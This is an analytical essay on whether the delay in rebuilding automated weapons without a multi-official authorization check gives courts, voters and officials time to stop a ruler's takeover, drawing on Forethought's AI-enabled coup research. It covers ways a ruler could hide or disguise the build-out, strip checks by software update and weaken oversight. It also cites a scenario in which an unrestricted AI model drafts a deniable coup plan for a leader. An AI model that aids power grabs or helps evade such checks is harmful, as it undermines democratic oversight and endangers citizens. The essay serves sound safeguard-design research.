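# Whether the time needed to rebuild automated force gives a ruler's opponents a chance to act

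## What the rebuild delay is and how to measure its worth

Rulers who use force at home have always needed other people to carry it out. Soldiers and police can hesitate, leak, refuse or change sides, and that possibility restrains a ruler whether or not the courts do. Automated weapons could remove this restraint. One proposal for restoring a restraint is the authorization check, a mechanism that stops an automated weapon from acting unless several designated people approve. If automated weapons have this check, a ruler who wants unchecked force must build it. Unchecked force means automated weapons or police machines that obey one person or a small group without such approval. The rebuild delay is the time from the ruler's decision to build unchecked force until enough of it is in service to use. The delay's worth depends on what elections, courts, defecting officials, protesters and foreign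 governments can do before it ends.

### Why rulers have needed people to obey

In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) quoted a forecast that robot soldiers would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The timing was wrong, but she took the possibility seriously. In *On Violence*, the book that grew out of the essay, she held that no government had ever rested on violence alone. She argued that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could change that. Roger Berkowitz, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), applied the passage to drones but added that somebody still has to build, program and maintain the machines. He thought this a weak restraint, since programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves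 far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can.

Whether soldiers refuse to join a coup depends on what they expect other soldiers to do, as well as on their consciences. Tom Davidson of Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, explained this in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so each guesses what the others will do and tries to end up on the winning side. A plotter's main task is therefore to make success look certain. Plotters capture a radio station and broadcast believable claims of support, or they gather the senior officers, announce that everyone in the room has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. Soldiers who expect one another to uphold the constitution will likewise tend to uphold it, which Davidson thinks is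 why an American president would get little active help from the military in seizing power.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the recent case of South Korea, where various commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. *Liberty by Design* makes the stronger, general claim that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order, but this is too strong historically because troops did fire in Beijing in 1989. Still, a ruler who gives such an order cannot be certain that soldiers will obey, and that uncertainty restrains him even before anyone has refused.

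With enough automation, a ruler would no longer have to wonder whether his forces would obey him. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument in detail. Robots and drones that fully replace soldiers could take orders from a single person, and whoever specifies the system decides in advance whom it obeys. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might well permit the military to program such robots just to follow the commander-in-chief. The report stresses that it is discussing machines much more capable than those of 2025. Militaries are moving in that direction, though. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* notes that the United States set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026.

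### The check, and the objection that a ruler can leave it out

Forethought proposes spreading control over the machines. Orders would either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or require approval from several high-ranking officials, possibly with a judicial veto. Forethought's policy post lists "multi-party authorization schemes" alongside geofencing (technical limits on where a weapon can operate) and caps on the autonomous force any one human can command. Neither the proposal nor the post specifies the technical mechanism. Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a general design that would suit the purpose. Permission is controlled outside the AI model, so an adversary cannot bypass it by persuading the model, and the system aborts a high-stakes action if authorization does not arrive in time.

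Suppose a president orders drones to clear a square, but the drones can't move unless three of five named officials agree. This check is weaker than the one automation removes, because a ruler can pressure five officials more easily than thousands of soldiers. Still, it returns the decision to people. Machines that refuse unlawful orders on their own would be an alternative, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* points out that governments promise human control of military AI, and a machine with the power to refuse conflicts with that promise.

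The obvious objection is that a check restrains only the weapons that contain it, and whoever orders the next weapon can leave it out. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. The United States has little law to prevent this. According to Forethought's policy post, only a Department of Defense directive governs autonomous weapons there, and the government could rescind it at any time. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* adds that the 2025 National Security Strategy vows American dominance in such weapons. The government therefore seems unlikely to volunteer new restraints.

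A government can refuse a supplier's limit and still have other suppliers to turn to, as a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic shows. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected those terms on February 27, 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). *Killer robots are on the horizon*, by the journalist Ian Duncan, reported that other leading firms agreed to keep working with the military, although OpenAI said it had secured protections against the use of its system in autonomous weapons. The dispute is indirect evidence because it concerned a supplier's conditions of use rather than multi-person approval.

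Forethought replies that other powerful actors may defend a safeguard once it exists, and that many would-be autocrats may be opportunists who would take an opening but not work to create one. The argument from delay is different because it applies even to a determined ruler. He can leave the check out of the next weapon, but he does not have that weapon yet. Forethought describes building significant military force today as "inherently slow and visible". It takes many people a long time, and others would notice a private army and shut it down well before it could challenge a national military.

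This reply fails if the ruler can convert the weapons he already has. Davidson notes that a government controls the hardware of its military robots and can run AI software of its choice on them. If a software update can remove the check, nothing has to be rebuilt and the delay shrinks to almost nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. This suggests, though the group does not draw the inference itself, that engineers who want the check to be hard to remove have to design it in from the start. Oktenli proposes anchoring it in hardware that the AI system does not control. Other shortcuts require no engineering, such as replacing the officials who give approval, and the rebuild delay protects people only to the extent that all these shortcuts are closed.

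### The margin

Security engineers have long measured protection in time. In an article for *Cyber Defense Magazine*, Winn Schwartau says that under what he calls time-based security, a barrier protects you if it holds for longer than detection and reaction take together. His example is a jewellery shop whose window breaks at once and so offers no protection. The alarm takes one second and the police take two minutes, which leaves the thieves 121 seconds with the jewels. The US military's criteria for electronic security systems, *UFC 4-021-02NF*, use a similar principle called "Detect, Delay, and Respond". Once an intruder is detected, guards must arrive in less time than the intruder needs to do the damage.

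Arms control analysts use a similar measure called breakout time, the time a state would need to produce a forbidden weapon once it decided to. A legal opinion from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, discusses the "timely warning" standard in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The standard concerns whether the United States would learn of diverted nuclear material well before the other state could turn it into a weapon.

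None of these sources deals with a ruler who replaces his own army, but the reasoning carries over. Let R be the rebuild delay. Let H be the hidden interval, the part of R that passes before anyone able to respond knows of the project. Let T be the response time, which a given form of opposition needs from learning of the project to stopping it or removing the ruler. Then

margin = R − H − T

If the margin is negative, that form of opposition comes too late. H is subtracted first because opponents can't use a delay they don't know about. If the project stays secret until the force is ready, H equals R and no response, however quick, arrives in time.

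Each form of opposition has its own T and therefore its own margin, so a country has no single figure. T must also include the time it takes for news to reach the people who would act on it. If an intelligence officer discovers the project and needs three months to get evidence before a judge, those three months count toward the court's T.

Suppose the rebuild takes 18 months and stays hidden for the first 10. Opponents then have 8 months to act once they discover it. A court that needs 4 months to halt the project would succeed with 4 months to spare, but an election due 14 months after the discovery would come 6 months too late.

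If the secret instead lasts only 2 months, and nothing about the court, the voters or the factory changes, opponents have 16 months instead of 8. The court then has 12 months to spare, and an election held 14 months after discovery comes 2 months before the opponents' time runs out. A month of secrecy takes as much time from opponents as a month cut from the rebuild.

Elections need more care, because most happen on a fixed date. In the first version, discovery came in month 10 after the ruler's decision, and the vote came 14 months later, in month 24. If the calendar fixes the vote in month 24, discovery in month 2 only lengthens the wait to 22 months, and the vote is still 6 months late.

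| Form of opposition (invented figures, R = 18 months) | Margin if H = 10 | Margin if H = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Court that needs 4 months | +4 | +12 |
| Election 14 months after discovery | −6 | +2 |
| Election fixed in month 24 after the decision | −6 | −6 |

So early warning helps a court, which can start work the day it learns of the project. It does little for voters whose election falls after the force is ready, unless somebody can bring the vote forward. A ruler who can choose when to start has a strong reason to do so just after an election. A defeated incumbent also usually keeps command until the successor takes office, so a ten-week transition would use up the 2-month margin in the middle row.

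### Two refinements

R ends when the ruler has enough force to use, which may be long before the factory completes the order. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. In Davidson's illustration, 10 per cent of the force being loyal to the plotter could be enough if the rest default to doing nothing in a crisis. He does not claim this for every case. Two-thirds of an army who all know that they are on the same side will defeat the remaining third.

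The effect on the sum can be large. Suppose that the 18-month order arrives in equal monthly batches from the start of month 9 to the end of month 18, and that a tenth of it is enough. R is then 9 months. If the hidden interval is 10 months, the ruler has a usable force before anyone has heard of it. If it is 2 months, the court still wins, but by 3 months instead of 12. The check itself can also help the ruler, though this is an inference and not a point that Davidson or Oktenli makes. A small unchecked force needs the other nine-tenths to be inactive, and the checked weapons abort without authorization. If the ruler can prevent the required approvals, for instance by detaining the approvers, those weapons will neither attack nor defend anyone.

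T can grow while the ruler builds, because a head of state, unlike a jewel thief, can often slow the response. Davidson describes the usual course of an executive coup. Political scientists also speak of a self-coup, a rapid, illegal seizure of extra power by a leader already in office, but the process Davidson describes is typically gradual. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to draw power into the executive. His clearest case is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades before it became authoritarian, and he cites Hungary as a more recent example of checks disappearing gradually. In the worked example, a court that needed 4 months when the project began might need 9 by the time anyone brings it a case. With 8 months left, it would act a month too late. The relevant T is therefore the one that holds after discovery, under whatever pressure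 the ruler has applied by then. A figure taken from calmer years will make the opposition look faster than it is.

### What the answer turns on

Whether the margin is positive in a real country depends on quantities that the formula does not specify. The first is how long it would take to build a usable unchecked force, and how far AI would shorten the work. The second is how much of that time could pass in secret, given that programmers, electricians and suppliers would know at least part of what they were making. The third is how quickly rulers have consolidated power in the past, and how quickly courts, voters, crowds, defectors and foreign governments have stopped them. Even a large margin gives opponents only a chance to act. Someone has to believe the warning and be willing to act on it while the ruler still depends on people who can refuse him.

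## The case that the delay protects against a takeover

A ruler who needs a year or more to build unchecked force is vulnerable throughout. Other people can see the work, he still depends on some who may refuse him, and he may lose his office or his excuse before he finishes. These risks would deter many leaders from starting. Most of the material for this case comes from Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, and from interviews with Davidson. These sources do not discuss a rebuild delay, so applying their claims about coups to one is an inference.

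### Visibility

The slow build-up that Forethought describes would employ many people, all of them possible witnesses. Davidson made a similar point about AI developers on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Hundreds of people help to develop a leading model, so colleagues might notice and report anyone who tried to make it serve private ends. If building unchecked weapons takes a workforce of that size, the build-up should not stay secret for long.

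Witnesses help only if some of them understand what they are making and can tell someone with the power to stop it. Forethought's example is a private army, which the state has strong reasons to shut down. A head of state would be harder to stop. The same report warns that he could abuse procurement procedures to build a personal guard, and the work might then look like any other defence contract. It also warns that AI could make a build-up fast and secret, in which case there might be hardly any witnesses.

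A ruler may get his way even without secrecy. Davidson told AXRP that a company head who wants AI systems secretly loyal to him has to hide this from staff and auditors, whereas a president can do everything "in plain sight" by claiming a legitimate reason for each step. In Davidson's scenario, tension with China is rising and the United States is hurrying to deploy military AI. The president says that the machines will naturally obey the commander-in-chief. Critics point out that he could stage a coup, but he has supporters and a record of punishing people who resist him, and he wins without hiding the deployment at any point.

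An existing authorization check would make that harder. Davidson's president only has to continue an old default, since nobody has expected drones to check whether an order is lawful. If approval by several officials is already standard, the president has to order weapons without it, and somebody has to write the omission into a specification. Opponents can prove that a part is missing much more easily than they can prove a motive. This argument is an inference, and it works best where a statute requires the check. Davidson thinks a robot army loyal to the president would violate the intent of the US Constitution but perhaps not its text, so without a statute, a judge who saw the omission might have no clear rule to enforce.

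### Dependence

Davidson explained on AXRP that a ruler's need for other people also limits how openly he can act. Leaders who expand their power from within can rarely do so brazenly, because they need an ideology and a justification for each move that their supporters can rally behind.

Until a ruler has the automated forces, he still relies on people and on checked weapons. Forethought expects that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working after a coup if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and that the new ruler could replace even his loyal supporters. The report does not draw the conclusion, but it follows that the ruler is weakest while the project is under way, because it reveals his intention and gives people who learn of it their best reason to refuse him while refusal still has an effect.

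The delay protects against a takeover only if the ruler needs active help during the rebuild, and the people he needs understand what is coming and can act together. The first condition is doubtful, because staying in office for 18 months is much easier than seizing power. If soldiers expect one another to obey, they protect whoever is in office, even if many of them hate him. While the ruler waits for a factory to deliver, he needs soldiers only to carry on as usual, not to fire on anyone. If a court orders the factory to stop and he ignores the order, he again benefits if nobody acts.

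The ruler may also have enough loyal human force already, and automation could make a small loyal force count for more. In an army of 100,000 soldiers, a guard of 2,000 loyal to him is 2 per cent. If checked machines replace 90,000 of the other soldiers, the guard becomes 20 per cent of the people who remain, double the 10 per cent in Davidson's illustration. These numbers are invented, but the guard's share rises whenever machines replace only soldiers outside it.

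Whether the machines can be used against the ruler in that situation depends on who can give them orders. If every order has to come from him and the officials can only approve or block it, they can never turn the machines against him, and his guard faces only the 8,000 other soldiers. If the officials can also give orders without him, the guard faces the machines too. Forethought describes an arrangement closer to the second case, in which lower-level officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons and a senior official can command the larger force only through them. These officers might be able to resist a ruler as well as refuse his orders. If the officials have only a veto, the ruler is safer during the rebuild than the dependence argument assumes.

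One reply to the objection about loyal troops is that a guard can protect the ruler more easily than the rebuild. Davidson told AXRP about a military regime in Ghana that faced such wide dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers had the guns, but the country could not function well without everyone else's cooperation. A guard can't do engineers' work, and a rebuild that needs engineers, suppliers and tax revenue for 18 months is open to the same kind of pressure.

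The other reply is that a ruler who can replace all his human allies can also replace his guards, and their commander may see this coming. He might demand something in return for his loyalty, or stage a coup before the machines arrive. This is less reassuring if the ruler includes the commander in the small group that the unchecked force will obey, because the commander then has a reason to protect the factory.

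The argument is weakest in countries where the ruler already has loyal troops and few independent institutions. Davidson thinks the leaders of China and Russia have already completed at least half of the steps towards an executive coup, and he admits that preventing one there sometimes feels hopeless to him. A coup would be harder in the United States, where he expects soldiers to offer little help. He mentions friction between Donald Trump and the military when Trump wanted its help to deter certain protests. A president there would probably have to create a loyal guard first, a visible step that would give others more time to stop him.

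### Opportunism

Witnesses and reluctant soldiers matter only after a ruler has begun a takeover, but a safeguard might also keep some leaders from starting one. Forethought suggests that many would-be autocrats are opportunists. If so, even a safeguard that a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts. In one of Forethought's examples, a leader has no thought of a coup until he consults an unrestricted superintelligent AI model, which points out that seizing power would best serve his aims and drafts a plan that he can plausibly deny. Without access to that model, he may never consider a coup.

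A rebuild delay should strengthen this effect, although Forethought does not say so. A frightened president with an obedient drone fleet can decide to use it in one evening. If the drones need approvals he cannot get, he has to start rebuilding the fleet without that requirement and keep choosing to continue for 18 months, even as his mood and advisers change. The opportunism argument can therefore work even where every form of opposition would be too slow to stop a takeover, because a leader who is put off by the delay never attempts one.

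This case depends on how many leaders are opportunists, which nobody can measure directly. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that coups have been common when people could get away with them. He counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside the most mature democracies. The pattern fits the argument, but it would look the same if mature democracies had just as many ambitious officers and more soldiers who refused to follow them. Davidson also expects the heads of AI companies to increase their power incrementally, though he says something as egregious as building in a secret loyalty may be a step too far for them. He offers no data for this judgement of their character.

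A leader can also acquire the means for a takeover before he wants to misuse them. Forethought points out that heads of state have reasons to want loyal AI that have nothing to do with a coup, and that military competition pushes them to deploy it quickly. A president might drop the approval requirement because he thinks it makes the weapons too slow against a foreign enemy. Eighteen months later he has an unchecked force and the opportunity to misuse it. The delay did not deter him, because he was not planning a takeover while he waited.

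The answer has to be that other people would keep the check in place even against a well-meaning president, and Forethought gives several reasons why removable safeguards can survive:

- A government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this is a weak protection when other suppliers are willing to step in.
- Removing shared control takes power away from other officials, who have a reason to resist, and a coalition may be able to preserve even a safeguard that one leader has the formal authority to abolish. This fits an authorization check well, since each approver loses a veto when the check goes.
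- A leader will find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that costs little. An approval that takes ten seconds gives him a poorer excuse than one that takes ten minutes.
- Before anyone knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have an interest in making sure that nobody can.

The last reason applies mainly to adopting the check, because a president who already commands the weapons knows who would benefit from removing the check. Together, these reasons make a casual removal less likely, but they offer much less protection against a leader who has already replaced the officials and legislators who would object.

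### Duration

A long rebuild can also outlast the conditions that allowed the ruler to begin it. Elected leaders serve limited terms, may lose their majorities, and often justify unusual measures by an emergency that may pass. This argument is an inference from those facts, and neither Forethought nor Davidson makes it.

Suppose a term lasts 48 months and the rebuild takes 18. A ruler must start by month 30 to finish before the term ends. If the rebuild takes 36 months, he must start by month 12. A rebuild that takes R months and starts s months into a term of L months will be unfinished when the term ends if s + R is greater than L. A ruler who starts early will therefore run out of time only if the rebuild takes most of the term. He may, however, lose his legislative majority before the term ends. If he starts in month 3 and needs 30 months, a new majority elected in month 24 could refuse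 to fund the last nine months.

This protection can work even if the project stays secret. If voters remove a president because of high prices, he also loses command of a project they have never heard of. The hidden interval then equals the whole rebuild delay and every margin is negative, but he leaves office before the weapons are ready. This assumes that he accepts the result or lacks the force to defy it.

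But he might win again, and he can try to extend the emergency. Forethought notes that war, pandemics, natural disasters and political instability could all lead to rapid deployment under emergency powers with minimal oversight. A three-month emergency would end long before an 18-month rebuild was finished, and the ruler would need a new reason to continue. But the rivalry with China in Davidson's scenario could easily last longer than any rebuild. A ruler can also invent a danger. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state launches a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure and blames it on a foreign power to justify his emergency powers.

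An authorization check could apply only to the use of automated force at home. It would then barely hinder a war abroad, so the ruler could not easily cite that war as a reason to remove it. Forethought raises, as a more speculative idea, a firm rule along these lines. Fully autonomous weapons could not fire on a country's own citizens, so only the human army could deal with a domestic insurrection. The proposed rule makes an exception for foreign invaders inside the country, though, and a ruler might try to describe his opponents as invaders.

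A delay also helps only if something changes during it. Davidson told AXRP that refusing to sell powerful AI to autocracies might be "just a delaying tactic", because China would eventually develop its own and sell it to them. The same doubt applies to a rebuild delay. If voters remove the ruler but nobody cancels the contracts, his successor takes over a half-finished unchecked force and needs only the remaining months to complete it. The successor may be an opportunist who would never have started such a project himself but would finish one. The delay protects the country beyond one election only if the new government dismantles the force it has just gained control of.

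## The case that a prepared ruler makes the delay worthless

The ruler decides when the rebuild begins and may be able to hide it, so a long rebuild does not by itself protect opponents. If a 36-month rebuild stays hidden for 34 months, opponents have 2 months to act, compared with 3 months if they discover a 6-month rebuild halfway through. This objection to authorization checks does not seem to have been published. Its parts come from Forethought's coup report and from political scientists who study dictatorships, and applying them to a rebuild delay is an inference.

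Suppose that a project stays hidden for a share h of the time it takes, so that H = hR. The margin is then (1 − h)R − T, which is positive only if

R > T / (1 − h)

If a court needs 4 months to stop a rebuild and the ruler hides half of it, the rebuild must take more than 8 months for the court to act in time. If the ruler hides nine-tenths of it, the rebuild must take more than 40 months. Engineers who make a check hard to replace lengthen the rebuild (R), but they don't reduce the fraction of it that the ruler can hide (h).

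A ruler can also prepare in the open. Arms control has the same problem, because a state with a large civilian nuclear industry can have a short breakout time without breaking any rule. Suppose that 14 months of an 18-month rebuild go to work that is lawful and useful anyway, such as building a drone factory and training people to run it. If the ruler finishes that work before he decides to drop the check, R is only 4 months. A court that needs 4 months to act then has no time to spare, even if it learns of the decision on the first day.

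### Forethought's secret build-out

Forethought thinks AI could greatly reduce the people and time needed to build an army. It expects a single leading AI project to contribute more intellectual work to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Once AI can also do physical work, machines could design and manufacture weapons without any people who might leak the plans. Building an army this way is the only route to a military coup Forethought describes that does not require the armed forces to have deployed AI weapons first, so the builder would not need to use the checked weapons.

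Forethought illustrates this with a company rather than a government. The company's AI systems automate AI research, then other office work, then physical labour, and replace all the staff. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which disable key officials and patrol the capital.

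Everyone in this scenario can see the factories and the robots, and the government is worried enough to go to court. Opponents still lose, because the factories can switch to weapons faster than the government can act. The scenario is therefore better evidence for the danger of open preparation than of secret preparation, and a government that looked only for hidden arms factories would miss that danger. Forethought's proposed remedy fits this reading, since it would base oversight on what machinery could produce, whatever its owner intends to make.

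The report contains much less about a head of state, who could abuse procurement to build a personal guard. Unlike the executive, he already has a defence budget, and the agencies that would shut down a private army answer to him. But he probably does not own the AI systems that can do the work of thousands of engineers, so somebody has to give him access, and the people who run those systems may see what he uses them for.

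Automation also has to be nearly complete before it removes most of the risk that a witness will talk. Suppose each person on the project independently has a 2 per cent chance of telling an outsider before it ends. With 5,000 people, a leak is practically certain. If AI replaces 98 per cent of them, 100 people remain and the chance of a leak is still about 87 per cent. With 10 people it falls to about 18 per cent. These figures are invented, and a ruler would choose people less likely to talk, but they show why he may gain little secrecy until he has replaced almost the whole workforce. The few who remain also know more than an ordinary welder would. In *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (2016), a review of game-theoretic work on dictatorship, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik cite a model in which the chance of betrayal by his own lieutenants limits a dictator's ability to defend himself.

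People outside the project may also notice it, because factories need land, electricity and materials, and somebody has to account for the money. To create more potential witnesses, Forethought recommends protecting whistleblowers, telling legislators from all major parties what the most advanced AI systems can do, and setting up AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. The last would partly replace the human witnesses that automation removes. But these are only recommendations, and Forethought gives no evidence of how often a secret like this would come out. A president may also be able to block the measures before he starts the project.

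Faster technology could hurt a ruler's opponents even if the ruler hid the same share of the rebuild as before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that when technology accelerates and institutions don't, the effect is like slowing the institutions down. The paper compares fitting a century of technological change into a decade to living through that century awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. One of its examples is the US drug regulator, which has to give at least 15 days' public notice of an advisory committee meeting. The regulator held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. If AI cut an 18-month rebuild to 6 months and half of it stayed hidden, a court that needed 4 months to act would have 3 months instead of 9 and would finish a month late.

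### Purchases with an innocent explanation

Opponents can know about every weapon a ruler buys and still not know that he is preparing a takeover, because he could buy the same weapons for other reasons. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, expect Russia and China to push ahead with AI that makes lethal decisions on its own, and they give several reasons. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations and may run short of recruits, and both fear falling behind the United States. Autonomous weapons would also give the leaders of such regimes more central control and make them less dependent on soldiers who might one day challenge them.

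There is also a military case for dropping the approvals. Hill and Gerras think plans to keep a person involved in each decision are unrealistic, because fast, complicated operations would overwhelm the people deciding. They quote Frank Kendall, who said as US Air Force secretary, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." A president who wanted to remove an authorization check could repeat that sentence to a legislative committee, and many of its members would believe him.

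H should therefore run until opponents recognise the project as preparation for a takeover, which may be long after they first see it. Suppose that 5 in every 100 leaders who order unchecked weapons during a foreign crisis intend to use them for a takeover at home. A judge who knows only about the order should think a takeover unlikely. Now suppose that the weapons go to bases around the capital, and that leaders planning a takeover are ten times as likely as other leaders to send them there. The probability rises from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent. That might justify an urgent hearing, but most officers would not mutiny over it, and by then the weapons are already in place.

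The numbers are invented, but a real case could easily follow the same sequence, because it is harder to infer an owner's purpose from his factory than from where he sends the finished weapons. If the check applied only to use at home, some of the evidence would come earlier, because an order to leave the check out during a foreign war would itself be suspicious.

A false explanation can also hurt the ruler later. If he tells thousands of engineers and officers that they are defending the country, he doesn't have to hide the work from them, but they haven't agreed to help him overthrow its constitution. Some may leave or talk when they learn what the work is for. A small group of willing conspirators would be less likely to turn on him, but it could do far less of the work.

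### Svolik's model of power taken in steps

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Milan Svolik, *American Journal of Political Science*, 2009) presents a formal model of how a ruler escapes the control of the people he governs with. A dictator shares power with his allies and tries to take more of it in steps. The allies observe these steps imperfectly, so they can't be sure whether a worrying sign means a power grab. They can punish him by rebelling, and while they are strong, a rebellion would probably succeed, so the threat restrains him. Each unpunished step shifts power from them to him, until they can no longer threaten him credibly. Svolik calls the dictatorship contested while the threat lasts and established once it has gone.

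A ruler can make himself safe in small steps even if his allies act sensibly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rebellion would have an 80 per cent chance of success at the start, each step lowers that by 15 percentage points, and the allies will rebel only if their chance is at least 50 per cent. After three steps it is 35 per cent, so they will not rebel. If they have a 30 per cent chance of noticing each step, he completes all three unnoticed about a third of the time. They could rebel at every doubtful sign, but then they would sometimes risk their lives over a false alarm.

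The result assumes that the ruler needs allies at the beginning, that they can't see everything he does, and that both sides are rational and self-interested. It also assumes that he can't make a binding promise to stop, because no court or other authority stands above him to enforce it. Gehlbach and colleagues, who include Svolik, attribute the dictator's ability to usurp power to the combination of imperfect information and this commitment problem.

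Only part of this carries over to a democracy. The ruler's motives do, since Gehlbach and colleagues say that the models they review give dictators and democrats the same desires but constrain them to different degrees. The lack of an enforcer does not carry over, at least at first, because a democracy has institutions that let people make commitments others can rely on. Their leading example is an independent high court. A court can halt a weapons contract without anybody risking his life, so opponents can act on much weaker evidence than a group of generals would need. Legislators can demand documents, and voters can remove the ruler without knowing anything about the project.

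But a ruler who fills the courts with loyalists moves his country towards the conditions of the model, possibly while the factory is still being built. In that case, the model fits the last months of the rebuild better than the first. The 2009 model also covers only the conflict between a dictator and the elites he rules with, which Svolik separates in a later book from the dictator's conflict with the wider population. It therefore applies more to defecting officials than to crowds or voters. Dictatorships are also not always as unrestrained as the simplest version of the model suggests. Boix and Svolik (2009) note that even those without a legislature or a party often keep a ruling council or politburo that may restrain the leader.

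A rebuild also favours opponents more than the steps in Svolik's model do. Each successful step in that model makes the ruler stronger, whereas a half-built drone gives him nothing, so opponents who discover the factory in month 10 may be as strong as they were in month 1. This advantage shrinks if the weapons arrive in batches, and it disappears if the ruler has been taking other steps in the meantime.

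### Weakening opponents during the rebuild

The ruler can slow his opponents' response while he rebuilds, so a long rebuild partly helps him. It gives him more time to replace generals, prosecutors and judges before he has to reveal why he replaced them.

A model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, summarised by Gehlbach and colleagues, helps show what a prepared ruler gains. Four members of a ruling group have power 3, 4, 5 and 10, and any subgroup with more power than the rest can eliminate them. The strongest member can't defeat the other three together, because their combined power is 12. But he could defeat any two of them, so none of them is safe in a smaller group that includes him. The three therefore combine and eliminate him. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the fate of Lavrentii Beria, whom other members of the Soviet Politburo eliminated after Stalin's death.

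The strongest member could escape by adding 3 to his power, as a new unchecked force would do for a ruler, which would give him 13 against 12. He could also escape by getting rid of the weakest member first, since the remaining two add up to only 9. The model does not include secret weapons or early dismissals, but the arithmetic suggests that a ruler who combines the two needs less of each. Removing one opponent can make a smaller force sufficient and so shorten R.

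The effect on the response time is easy to add to the margin. Let T₀ be the response time when the project begins, and suppose the ruler lengthens it by g months for every month that the project stays hidden. Then

margin = R − T₀ − (1 + g)H

In the earlier example of an 18-month rebuild, the court's response time grew from 4 months to 9 over 10 hidden months, so g was one half and opponents lost a month and a half for each month of secrecy. If they had discovered the project after 2 months, the court would have needed 5 months and had 11 to spare. The formula favors opponents because it assumes that the ruler stops slowing them down once they find out.

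Raising g is risky for the ruler, however. Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, calls eliminating strong rivals a double-edged strategy because it leaves them less able to punish the dictator in future but may provoke an immediate coup. The same should hold for a ruler in the middle of a rebuild. If he dismisses six commanders in a year, people will ask why, and they may discover the factory long before they otherwise would have. If he leaves the commanders alone to avoid attention, they will still be in their posts when the project becomes known. His best hope is to make changes that each look ordinary, but this takes longer and may not remove the people he fears most.

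Officers do not always defend one another, though. Each may hope that somebody else will risk confronting the ruler, so a large, capable group can watch him remove its members one by one. An authorization check with many approvers could have the same weakness. Five officials who can each veto the use of existing weapons have no particular duty to investigate the next ones, and each can assume that one of the other four is doing so.

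### Testing and stationing the weapons

Before a ruler can rely on a stock of drones in a warehouse, he has to know that the weapons work together, obey the right people and won't break down when first used. Then he has to move them near the places where he would use them. Suppose this final stage takes V months and he can neither hide it nor explain it away. Then H can be no longer than R − V, so the margin is at least V − T.

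R no longer matters here. If V is 6 months, a court that needs 4 months has at least 2 to spare, even if the ruler kept everything before the final stage secret. If he has slowed the court so that it needs 9 months, it could be 3 months late, and the years of construction before the final stage don't help it. Against a well-prepared ruler, opponents may be able to count on only the last few months of the delay.

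V is hard to estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up research least where it depends on slow or expensive experiments, and field trials of weapons may be among them. But Forethought suggests that a head of state with exclusive access to powerful AI could ask it whether the military's systems were loyal enough to support a coup, and a good answer might let him skip some of the trials. He also needs less testing and less space if a small force is enough. Trials that look like preparation for a foreign war don't count as visible, because they give nobody who sees them a reason to act.

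Forethought recommends that many independent parties test military AI systems in a wide range of scenarios before anyone deploys them. If a law required this for every autonomous weapon, an honest government would lose some time in a crisis. A ruler who wanted unchecked weapons would have to show them to the testers or explain why he had skipped the tests. Either way, opponents would learn something before the weapons left the factory.

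## How long a rebuild would take and whether AI shortens it

The 18-month rebuild in the examples so far is invented. A real rebuild could take days or years, depending mostly on what the ruler already has. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the rebuild time for weapons with an authorization check, so any range has to be inferred from similar cases. Three recent cases help: a Pentagon drone programme that fell short of its goal, Ukraine's wartime drone production, and the Pentagon's replacement of one of its AI suppliers in 2026.

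### The stages of a rebuild

A rebuild starts with design, when somebody decides what the weapon must do and whom it obeys. Engineers write the software and make it work with radios, sensors and command systems. Factories produce the weapons, and crews test them. Finally, the weapons go to bases near where the ruler would use them, along with operators, chargers, spare parts and repair staff.

AI can speed up design and software most, because both consist largely of thinking. Forethought expects that a sufficiently advanced system could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. Production depends on motors, batteries and machine tools, and a better design doesn't make up for late deliveries. Robots might eventually speed up production too, but they have to be built first. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost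 less than $1 once more are made. Simulation can catch some faults before a field trial, but the trial still takes place outdoors at the speed of the machines. Stationing the force requires buildings, lorries and trained people, although autonomous weapons need fewer operators.

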